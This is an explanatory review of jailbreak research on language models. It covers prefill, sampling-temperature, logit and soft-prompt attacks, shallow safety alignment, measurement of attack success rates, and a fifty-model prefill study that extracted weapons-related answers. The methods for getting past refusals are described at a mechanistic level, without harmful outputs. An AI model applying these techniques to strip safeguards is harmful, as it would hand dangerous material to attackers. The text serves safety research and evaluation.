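# Decoding-time and soft-prompt attacks on safety-trained language models, and their use for collecting harmful text and for covert attacks

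## How a language model chooses its words and what an attacker can change

A large language model continues a passage of text by computing how probable each possible next piece is. Separate software then picks one piece, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT work this way, as do the models that companies publish for anyone to download. Developers train most of these models to refuse requests for harmful material, and researchers call this training safety alignment.

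The best-known way to get around a refusal is a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model answers a request it would otherwise turn down. Two less familiar kinds of attack exploit the steps by which a model gets from a passage to its next word, rather than relying on clever wording. A decoding-time attack interferes with the model's choice of words as it writes its answer. A soft-prompt attack feeds the model optimised lists of numbers in place of words. Neither changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it learned in training.

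### From a passage to the next token

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) puts its usual size at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers that represents it. The model then computes only with such lists.

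The network's layers combine the embeddings until the list at the last position reflects the whole passage. Call that list h. Every token i in the vocabulary also has a learned list of its own, wᵢ, and the model compares the two:

zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

Here bᵢ is a learned constant, and the result zᵢ is the token's logit, a raw score that can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

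pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature, which is set by whoever runs the model rather than by training.

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The dog slept on the" and its vocabulary holds only four candidates. The logits from Hydari and Iqbal's own toy example give these probabilities.

| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
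|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| floor | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| bed | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| roof | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the probability of "roof" from about one in a thousand to about one in thirteen, without changing the logits.

Decoding is the procedure that turns these numbers into a chosen token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "sofa". Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Top-k sampling first discards all but the k most probable tokens and rescales the rest to add up to one. With k = 2 and T = 1, "sofa" gets 0.76 and "floor" 0.24. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. With p = 0.9, "sofa" and "floor" together reach only 0.839, so "bed" is kept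 too, and rescaling gives the three tokens probabilities of roughly 0.65, 0.21 and 0.14.

These settings exist to make generated text readable and were not designed for safety. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling because searching for the most probable continuation sent GPT-2 into repetitive loops. Sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens together have a substantial probability of being chosen.

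The chosen token is added to the passage, and the next set of logits depends on it. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the model's own computation is deterministic under controlled conditions, and that the randomness of sampling enters only in the decoder. This separation matters to an attacker because the decoder is ordinary code outside the weights. Training shapes the logits but doesn't control what the decoder does with them.

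### What safety training changes and what it leaves

Developers build a chat model in two stages. They first pre-train it on an enormous body of text, which produces a base model that can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. They then adjust its weights in post-training, using example answers and human preferences. Safety alignment, which is part of post-training, makes the model very likely to begin its reply to a harmful request with a refusal and very unlikely to begin with a compliant answer. The tokens that begin a compliant answer remain possible because the softmax formula gives every token a probability above zero.

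In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how much alignment shifts the token choices of Meta's Llama-2. They used greedy decoding to generate the aligned 7-billion-parameter version's answers to 1,000 varied instructions. At each position, they checked how highly the base model, given the same preceding text, ranked the token the aligned model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that shifted were mostly stylistic words, such as "However" and "Thank", and words that begin refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The shift was largest early in the answer, where refusals begin.

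The method somewhat overstates the agreement, because the base model was always continuing the aligned model's own answer, and halfway through a sentence there is often only one sensible next word. Llama-2 is also an old model. But later work on models' internal states found a similar result. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of true and false statements, for example about which country a city is in. They copied internal states from the true case into the false one and recorded where the swap moved the model's verdict towards "true". Those places mark where the network stores the fact. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps for the base and the fully post-trained model correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The internal direction associated with refusing, by contrast, differed between the two models. Simple facts like these are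 very different from the multi-step know-how that worries safety researchers.

The strong form of the claim is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment only teaches it which format to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that nobody had defined those terms, and instead measures how long a program one must add to a model to reach a given performance. After pre-training, SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B could already reach strong performance, but only with programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs were enough. Post-training therefore matters, largely because it makes existing abilities easier to use. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, also warns that the evidence does not show that post-training changes only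 style. The attacks rely only on the weaker claim, which seems sound, that a model that refuses to give an answer still has most of what it would need to write it.

### Where an attacker can intervene

The model computes P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), the probability of the next token given the request x and the answer so far (notation from Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*). Someone who controls the software around the model can tamper with this process at four points.

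A request normally enters the model as embeddings from the vocabulary table. A person running the model can instead insert a soft prompt, a set of vectors that are found by optimisation and correspond to no word. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) did this in *Soft Prompt Threats*.

Later in the computation, the attacker can add to or subtract from the logits before the softmax, for instance by amounts that a second model supplies. The attacker can also change the sampling rule by adjusting temperature, top-k or top-p, or by banning particular tokens. Finally, the attacker can write the opening of the answer, which is called a prefill. If the prefill is k tokens long, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ, the model draws its first token from P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ). The request may be word for word one that the model would have refused without the prefill.

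A jailbreak prompt, by contrast, must consist of real tokens. The attacker submits it like any other message, and the decoder runs as its operator intended. Anyone can therefore paste it into a chatbot, but the provider can also read and filter it.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model's weights through further training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which ten adversarial examples were enough to undo a model's refusals. Abliteration also edits the weights, to remove the tendency to refuse. Both changes persist, whereas a decoding-time attack must be run again for every answer. But a decoding-time attack doesn't require training the target model, and it leaves no altered copy.

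### What each level of access permits

People can use a hosted model only through its provider's interface, whereas anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model. Struppek and colleagues point out that the provider of a hosted model can filter requests and answers, while a person running an open-weight model can switch such filters off. The open-weight model's only remaining protection is the refusal behavior that training put into its weights.

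| Access | What the user can do | Attacks it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send messages and read replies, sometimes with a choice of temperature or top-p | Jailbreak prompts, repeated tries, changed sampling settings where the service offers them |
| Text plus continuation of a supplied prefix | Also write the start of the model's answer | Prefill attacks |
| Numerical token probabilities | Also see how probable the candidate next tokens are | Searches for an effective prompt, guided by the numbers |
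| Full weights | Run and alter every step | All of the above without filters, plus changed logits, soft prompts, fine-tuning and abliteration |

Hosted services fall in the first three rows, depending on what the provider exposes, and an open-weight model is always in the last. The rows are not strictly cumulative, because a service may show probabilities without letting the user supply a prefix for the model to continue. Probabilities alone let a user observe the model's choices but not alter them. If the service also continues prefixes, the user can read the probabilities, pick a token by any rule, send the lengthened answer back and repeat. This amounts to a slow way of running the decoder from outside the service.

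### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers compare attacks by their attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer that a specified judge counts as harmful. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it is easy to conclude more from this percentage than it supports.

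An attack's measured success rate depends on how many tries count as one attempt. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The rate also depends on whether a study counts tries or requests. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of automated testing, divides successful attacks by attempted attacks, so one success in ten tries at a single request scores 10%. Measuring the share of requests that succeeded at least once would give 100%.

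Struppek and colleagues controlled for the number of tries. Their prefill attack allowed 115 tries per request (23 strategies in five versions each), so they also gave the model each plain request 115 times with no prefill. One version of DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests in this control. Without the control, all of those successes would have been attributed to the attack. Somebody collecting harmful text can discard the failures, so what matters to them is whether any try succeeds. A comparison of two attacks needs the same number of tries for each.

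Results also depend on which requests are tested. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly forbidden requests from an earlier evaluation, which had reported that models answered between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. Some requests only asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests under "political activities".

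The judge causes the most problems. The simplest kind searches for stock refusal phrases and records a success when it finds none. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) still uses such a judge, with 30 phrases, as its primary metric alongside a language-model judge, and acknowledges that the phrase search may miss implicit refusals. A more serious fault is that this kind of judge also counts an answer as a success if it contains no refusal but is incoherent, off topic or too vague to act on.

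Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a judge around usefulness instead. A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal (1) or not (0), and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate answers on the same scale and took the median for each of 1,361 answers. On average, phrase matching scored answers 0.484 above the human scores, nearly half the scale, while StrongREJECT scored them 0.012 above. Phrase matching also ranked the attacks in the wrong order. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, its rank correlation with the human ranking was −0.394, compared with 0.846 for StrongREJECT. Their benchmark has 313 requests, chosen because major models refused them and a reader can check the answers.

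Part of the overshoot arises because jailbreaks can lower the quality of a model's answers. Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained away its safety behaviour, so any drop in score had to come from lost ability. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in aligned models tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers, and they also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. These jailbreaks changed the wording of the prompt, so the result may not hold for an attack that changes only the decoding, but it is a good reason to score such an attack by the usefulness of its output.

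Judges designed to assess content still disagree. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six of them against human labels on two datasets. JADES, which breaks a request into sub-questions and scores each, was the most accurate on the first dataset, at 92.3% against 89.5% for StrongREJECT. On the second, which contained no outright refusals, more than a third of the answers that the JailbreakBench judge labelled successes were failures according to the human labels. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the makers of JADES also compiled the first dataset, though JADES was the most accurate on the second as well.

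Nor does a good overall accuracy settle the matter. If a judge recognises a fraction TPR of true successes and wrongly passes a fraction FPR of failures, an attack with true success rate α will on average score

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On one model, the judge mistakes failed attacks for successes more often than the reverse, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the other, it more often mistakes successes for failures, and the measured rate is 46%.

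## Why the first words of an answer decide whether the model refuses

Safety-trained models tend to begin their refusals with the same few words. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a chat version of Google's Gemma-7B began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the models' safety depends mostly on these openings. On their account, safety training mainly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens and leaves those of later tokens close to their pre-trained values. They called this shallow safety alignment. If they are right, little prevents a model from complying once it has begun an answer without refusing, and a prefill exploits this by supplying the opening words.

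### The refusal opening as a shortcut

Qi and colleagues tested how much a refusal opening alone can reduce harmful answers. They took the base versions of both models, which had no safety training, and began each answer with the first words of a refusal, the reverse of what an attacker does with a prefill. GPT-4 then judged whether the finished answers were harmful.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B |
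|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The likely reason is that people who begin by declining seldom go on to help, and a base model learns this pattern from ordinary text. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its visible effect by making refusal openings more probable, without changing what the model would write after a different opening. Qi and colleagues call this a shortcut. The experiment shows only that the shortcut exists, so they also looked for evidence that real safety training uses it.

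### Comparing two models token by token

For this they needed harmful answers that they could hold fixed. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write an answer to each of the 330 instructions, and then fed those answers one token at a time to an aligned model and to its base version. At each position, both models assigned probabilities to the next token. The researchers measured how far apart the two sets of probabilities were with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

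D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the aligned model's probability for token i, qᵢ is the base model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. It becomes large when the aligned model gives high probability to tokens that were unlikely under the base model.

Suppose only two tokens can come first, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a compliant answer. If the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 and the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.90, the divergence is 2.16. Later in the answer, the choice may be between two ordinary words. If the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38 and the base model gives them 0.60 and 0.40, the divergence is below 0.001.

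For Llama-2 and Gemma, the measured divergence between the aligned model's next-token predictions and those of a model with no safety training was much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than over later ones. Once part of the answer was in place, the two models' predictions were close.

Qi and colleagues point out that a high KL divergence shows that training changed the probabilities, but not that the change made the model safer. Low values late in an answer should also be interpreted cautiously, because two models that continue the same text tend to agree, as in the comparison by Lin and colleagues.

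Fine-tuning experiments gave stronger evidence because the researchers intervened. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps (successive adjustments of the weights). The probabilities of the first few tokens changed the most. The researchers then repeated the training with a penalty on changes to the probabilities, which was much heavier for the first five tokens than for the rest. This preserved most of the refusals, with a final attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning.

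### Why training might stop at the opening

Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write example answers don't write one that starts explaining how to break into a house and then declines halfway through. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers it generates itself, has a similar gap. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it almost never receives a penalty for what it would write after one.

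Two later papers explain the effect through the mathematics of training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because every later prediction depends on them, while the signal for later tokens is diluted across a long context. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a theorem based on a base model's tendency to continue in the same vein as the existing text. Under the theorem's conditions, this tendency weakens the first training update at late positions, leaving them nearly unchanged. The tendency therefore persists at those positions and weakens the next update in the same way.

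If missing examples cause the problem, developers can write them. *Rethinking Deep Alignment* maintains, however, that shallow alignment is inherent in training a model to predict one token after another, in which case new examples might not be enough. Measurements on differently trained models count against the strong version of that claim, because the depth of alignment evidently varies with the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training had suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 after a standard method and 9.0 after a staged version of it. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before they answer, reports a KL divergence that stays high throughout harmful material. Even so, *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on another such method, treats shallow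 alignment as the normal condition of current models.

### What a supplied opening does to the probabilities

A prefill works by removing one factor from a product. Let h₁ … hₙ be the tokens of a harmful answer to request x. By the rules of conditional probability, the chance that the model writes the whole answer is

P(h₁ … hₙ | x) = P(h₁ … hₖ | x) × P(hₖ₊₁ … hₙ | x, h₁ … hₖ)

The first factor is the probability that the model opens this way, and the second is the probability that it continues once it has. Shallow training makes the first factor very small but barely changes the second. If an attacker writes the first k tokens, the model doesn't have to choose them, so only the second factor remains.

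A model might start a compliant answer to a harmful request one time in a thousand and, having started, finish it six times in ten. Its probability of giving the harmful answer is then 0.001 × 0.6, or 0.0006. If an attacker supplies the opening, the probability rises to 0.6, a thousand times higher. Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which training reduces the probability of the first harmful token to zero but leaves every later token certain once the first is in place. Such a model would pass every test that used only plain requests, even though anyone who could supply that first token would get the harmful answer.

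Their measurements on Llama-2-7B-Chat fit this picture fairly closely. They prefilled the first tokens of harmful answers and let the model continue. Without a prefill, the model gave no harmful answers. Most of the rise came with the first 5 tokens, which led to harmful answers for 42.1% of the requests. The rate was 51.5% with 10 tokens, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

Suppose that, after a prefill, the model had an independent chance q of switching to a refusal at each token. It would then complete a 200-token answer with probability (1 − q)²⁰⁰. A success rate of 57% corresponds to a q of about 0.3%. If q were 2%, the model would complete fewer than two answers in a hundred. Real refusals are not independent from one token to the next, but this rough calculation suggests that even a small chance of refusing at each token would defeat most prefills. When Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2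 extra training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, the success rate of the 5-token prefill fell to 2.8%.

Newer models remained vulnerable without added defences. In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and got harmful answers to 81.5% of requests with 10 tokens supplied, 78.8% with 20 and 68.5% with 40. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reported an average of 49.6% across five models and prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. The studies used different models and scoring methods, so their figures can't be used to rank the models.

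### The FAR.AI study of fifty models

These experiments all covered a handful of fairly small models. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, published what they describe as the largest study of prefill attacks to date. It covered 50 open-weight models from six developers, including DeepSeek-R1, Meta's Llama 3 and 4, Alibaba's Qwen3 family and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Some hosted services also accept prefills, though a provider can withdraw that option.

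The researchers tailored none of their 23 strategies to a particular model. Another language model wrote most of the prefills, so an attacker would need little skill to produce them. The main test used the 179 requests in ClearHarm, a dataset that focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and leaves out borderline cases.

Two automated judges scored the answers without seeing the prefills. GPT-OSS-Safeguard rated from 0 to 5 how much an answer would help somebody do harm, and Qwen3Guard labelled it harmful or not. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-OSS-Safeguard gave an answer at least 4 and Qwen3Guard labelled the same answer harmful. Struppek and colleagues reported the share of requests on which the best single strategy succeeded in at least one of its five versions, and the share on which at least one of the 115 prefills succeeded. The table's first column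 of figures gives the control without a prefill.

| Model | Plain request, 115 tries | Best single strategy, 5 tries | All strategies, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 74% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 9% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 1% | 32% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning in place | 1% | 17% | 25% |
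| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning bypassed | 30% | 91% | 100% |

The figures come from the paper's detailed results, which list 87% for the best strategy on Qwen3-Next Instruct, while the main text gives over 90%. For most of these models, a single well-chosen strategy obtained harmful answers to at least three-quarters of the requests, and trying all the strategies left almost no requests refused.

Because DeepSeek-R1 already answered so many requests without a prefill, prefilling added only 16 percentage points over 115 tries. With five tries, it added 42 points, from 54% without a prefill to 96% with the best strategy. Kimi-K2-Thinking demonstrates the attack more clearly, because prefilling took it from refusing nearly everything to refusing nothing.

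Larger models were not safer under attack. Across the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, all strategies together succeeded on 97% to 98% of requests. The prefills removed an advantage that the largest model had on plain requests. Over 115 tries without a prefill, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave a harmful answer to 93% of requests and the 405-billion version to 67%. Among the 2507 series of Qwen3 reasoning models, attack success rose with size, from 70% on the smallest to 84% on the largest.

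Averaged over six recent models, the three best strategies each succeeded on between 67% and 74% of requests. A prefill that only expressed general agreement succeeded on 20%, and one that also named the topic succeeded on 47%. These results count against the simplest reading of the shallow-alignment account, in which refusal depends only on the first few tokens. If that were true, almost any cooperative opening should disable refusal. Recent models often recover from a bare agreement, which suggests that the opening's content has to commit the model to the harmful subject, not just replace the start of a refusal.

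### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before the final answer. In its main test on these models, the FAR.AI team placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen models typically produced the harmful material there, then often refused in the final answer. The team still counted these cases as successes, having inspected the reasoning and found it well organised, often with numbered steps or working code. This seems right for a model running on the attacker's own computer, where the attacker can read the reasoning as easily as the answer. A user of a service that hid the reasoning would have seen only the refusal.

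Two models resisted better. GPT-OSS-120B mostly rejected harmful requests even after a prefill in its reasoning, and all strategies together succeeded on only 25% of them. Its protection depended heavily on the reasoning stage. When the researchers bypassed that stage, plain requests succeeded on 30% of the dataset in 115 tries, up from under 1%, and prefills succeeded on all of it. Against Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best single strategy failed on two-thirds of requests.

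Some of this apparent resistance comes from strict scoring. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, GPT-OSS-Safeguard found at least one sufficiently harmful answer to 95.5% of requests, and Qwen3Guard found one for every request. The published 75% counts only requests where both judges flagged the same answer. The judges differed more on GPT-OSS-120B with its reasoning in place. One gave 40% and the other 84%, and the figure fell to 25% when both had to agree. Requiring agreement is a sensible way to limit false alarms, but it makes the figures for these two models lower bounds rather than best estimates.

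The resistance also weakened when the researchers studied how a model usually responds and tailored a prefill to it. A tailored prefill succeeded on 92.2% of requests to GPT-OSS-120B without skipping the model's reasoning, and the harmful answers averaged 2,912 tokens, compared with 1,754 for the untailored strategies. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored prefill succeeded on 54.8% of requests, or 83.8% with a further modification. Struppek and colleagues say they did little prompt engineering to achieve these results. They still consider both models an improvement over earlier generations, and the figures for untailored attacks support this.

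### What prefilling does to accuracy

A prefill that gets a model past a refusal may also make its answer worse. To test this without harmful material, the FAR.AI team added prefills to ordinary test questions and measured how accuracy changed. They used MATH-500, which has 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. They tested only three models because of the cost.

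GPT-OSS-120B became much less accurate when the prefill bypassed its reasoning. Its accuracy on MATH-500 started at 96.2% and fell by between 10 and 54 percentage points under almost every strategy. The three strategies that were best at obtaining harmful answers lowered it by 17, 34 and 38 points. On GPQA Diamond, the average drop was 14.8 points. The tailored prefill, which let the model reason, lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on GPQA Diamond.

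The two Qwen3-Next models lost little or no accuracy on MATH-500 under most strategies, and some prefills slightly improved their scores. The exceptions were mainly strategies that interrupted the flow of the text, which also worked poorly as attacks. Both models largely kept their accuracy on GPQA Diamond, though it fell under some strategies. The damage to GPT-OSS therefore seems to come more from losing the reasoning stage than from the prefill itself.

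Struppek and colleagues argue that the loss often won't matter to an attacker, because many harmful requests call for facts rather than reasoning. That may be true of the requests they tested, but it applies less to an attacker who wants help with a technical problem whose solution isn't in any textbook.

The paper also compares prefilling with abliteration. Abliterated copies of the models gave harmful answers to 78.2% of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. The paper describes this as roughly equal to prefilling with all strategies available, but the abliterated models had five tries at each request, while the full set of prefills had 115. With five tries, the best single prefilling strategy reached 32%, 87% and 91% on the same three models, with the reasoning of GPT-OSS bypassed. At equal numbers of tries, abliteration did better on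 all three models, and much better on Qwen3-Next Thinking.

To compare quality, the researchers took the best harmful answer from each method and used GPT-5.2 to pick the one that was clearer, more complete and more detailed. It picked the prefilled answers from GPT-OSS-120B in 86.9% of pairs. For the Qwen models, it picked the abliterated answers in 85.8% of pairs for Instruct and 92.2% for Thinking. The tailored prefill raised prefilling's share of wins on Qwen3-Next Thinking to 28.5%. Struppek and colleagues call this comparison preliminary, but it suggests that neither method produces better text on every model.

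The study's success rates show that prefilling gets past refusal, but they are much weaker evidence that the harmful answers are reliable. Most of the requests sought general information and needed little reasoning, and none posed a specialised problem of the kind an expert might have. Both judges were automated, although a manual check found only a few errors. The most important limit is that nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, which would have required sensitive expertise. Struppek and colleagues expect most of them to be right because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. Their own mathematics results weaken that argument for GPT-OSS-120B, whose accuracy fell sharply under the prefills that were best at obtaining harmful answers.

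### When refusal comes back, and when it gives way later

The shallow-alignment account describes where training has its effect, but not what happens inside a model as it continues from a prefill. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied this in four small open-weight models by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones at the last token of the request. The prefill comes after that token, so it can't affect the reading. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a short prefill cut refusals from 100% to 3%, yet the requests that the model now answered scored as high for harm as those it had refused without the prefill, which means it complied even though its internal state still marked them as harmful.

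Kwon then tried to restore refusal by adding the internal signal for harm to the model's state at chosen positions in the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Adding the signal throughout this stretch restored refusal in 41% of cases, and adding it only to the first half restored it in 42%. Adding it only to the second half restored refusal in just 6%, even at double strength, and adding it only at the very beginning did so in 9%. The early part of the answer does decide whether the model refuses, as Qi and colleagues said, but that part spans several tokens rather than just the first.

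In a further test, Kwon blocked the early answer tokens from drawing on the prefill, and harmful continuations became much rarer. In a base model, which had no refusals to overcome, the same block cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while an equally strong block elsewhere had no effect. He concludes that a prefill works mostly by exploiting a language model's general tendency to continue what it has begun, and only to a small extent by disabling anything specific to safety. The work comes from a single independent researcher and mostly concerns models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Larger models refused somewhat more often under the same attack, with Qwen2.5-7B still refusing 24% of the requests and a 14-billion-parameter model 15%.

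If the model continues to register harm as it answers, it might be possible to bring out that recognition later in the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signal for harm becomes easier to read as a harmful answer grows longer. The signal is faint in the ordinary words of the answer, but when the researchers insert the special tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, the model's state separates harmful text from harmless text much more sharply. This may help explain why reasoning models in the FAR.AI study so often refused after writing harmful reasoning, because the final answer is also a fresh start, where a refusal is a natural way to begin. Nobody has tested that connection directly. If it holds, refusal is tied to the start of each part of the output more than to the very first tokens, and a model that writes in several parts has more than one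 chance to refuse.

A model can also start by declining a request and then drift into fulfilling it, which is why *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) criticises studies that examine only the first token of an answer. In the experiment with supplied refusals, Llama-2's base model still gave harmful answers to 16.4% of requests after the words "I cannot", though to only 2.1% after the longer apology. The base models had no safety training, and the aligned versions gave no harmful answers after any of the refusal openings. An attacker who can keep interfering after the opening has more ways to turn a refusal into compliance, for instance by letting a second model influence each choice of word.

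## Changing the sampling settings or the permitted output

An attacker can change which words a model chooses without a second model or any optimisation. Raising the temperature makes unlikely words more common. Forcing or banning particular tokens overrides the model's choice. Restricting the output to a fixed format, such as program code, can leave the model no way to write a refusal. Temperature controls and format restrictions are standard features of generation software, and most people who use them are not trying to produce harmful text.

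### Sampling past the refusal

Huang, Gupta and colleagues introduced the attack on sampling settings in October 2023, in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. According to *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), they showed that varying settings such as the temperature was enough to substantially raise the rate at which aligned models gave harmful answers.

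This follows from the softmax formula. Suppose again that only two tokens can begin an answer, and that at a temperature of 1 the refusing token has a probability of 0.98 and the compliant one 0.02. At a temperature of 2, the compliant token's probability rises to 0.125. At 0.5 it falls to 0.0004, and greedy decoding never picks it. Under greedy decoding, a model that puts 51% of its probability on the refusal therefore refuses every time, just like one that puts 99.9% there. Safety tests typically record one answer per request at one setting, so they can miss failures that a different setting or another try would reveal.

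Howard and colleagues measured the effect on seven open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and three sizes of Google's Gemma 4. They took the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten new answers to each at a temperature of 2. On average, 91.9% of the new answers were still refusals, with a low of 84% for Qwen3.8-27B on one of the three datasets. But over ten samples, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, received at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal.

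The study confirms that high temperatures still weaken refusal in recent models, but it isn't a replication of the 2023 result. It counted every answer that wasn't a refusal, harmful or not, and some of the prompts were harmless ones that the models had refused unnecessarily. It also capped answers at 128 tokens, which is too short to show whether a model would have given usable help.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was linked to the opening words of the response. On prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, 43% of the high-temperature samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of these samples no longer matched any known refusal opening, while the rest refused in different words.

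At ordinary temperatures the evidence is more mixed. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested 876 harmful requests on four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each request under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance for 18% to 28% of the requests. But full compliance was least common at the highest temperature tested, 1.0, where it fell to 3%. Larsen suggests that the answers may have become less coherent at that temperature. Much of the instability also came from borderline material. The verdict changed for 89% of the requests involving copyright, but for none of those about self-harm.

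Reasoning models may be more sensitive to temperature. In *SafeChain* (2025), a safety score for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2, while changes to top-p and top-k made little difference.

Larsen's results show why the average compliance rate is the wrong measure of this attack. A higher temperature can leave that rate unchanged, or even lower it, while making each answer less predictable, which helps an attacker who needs only one success.

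### Why the worst of many samples looks so much worse

The number of tries can matter more than the temperature. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat with no jailbreak, using the default temperature of Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. With one answer per request, none of three automated judges recorded any successes. With 100 answers per request, the results depended on the judge.

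| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Classifier from Huang and colleagues | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT criteria | 50% |
| Informal reading by an author | about 42% |

Even going by the two lowest figures, a model that appeared to refuse everything would eventually comply with many of the requests. A request that succeeds 0.7% of the time would almost always fail in a single test, but it has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries.

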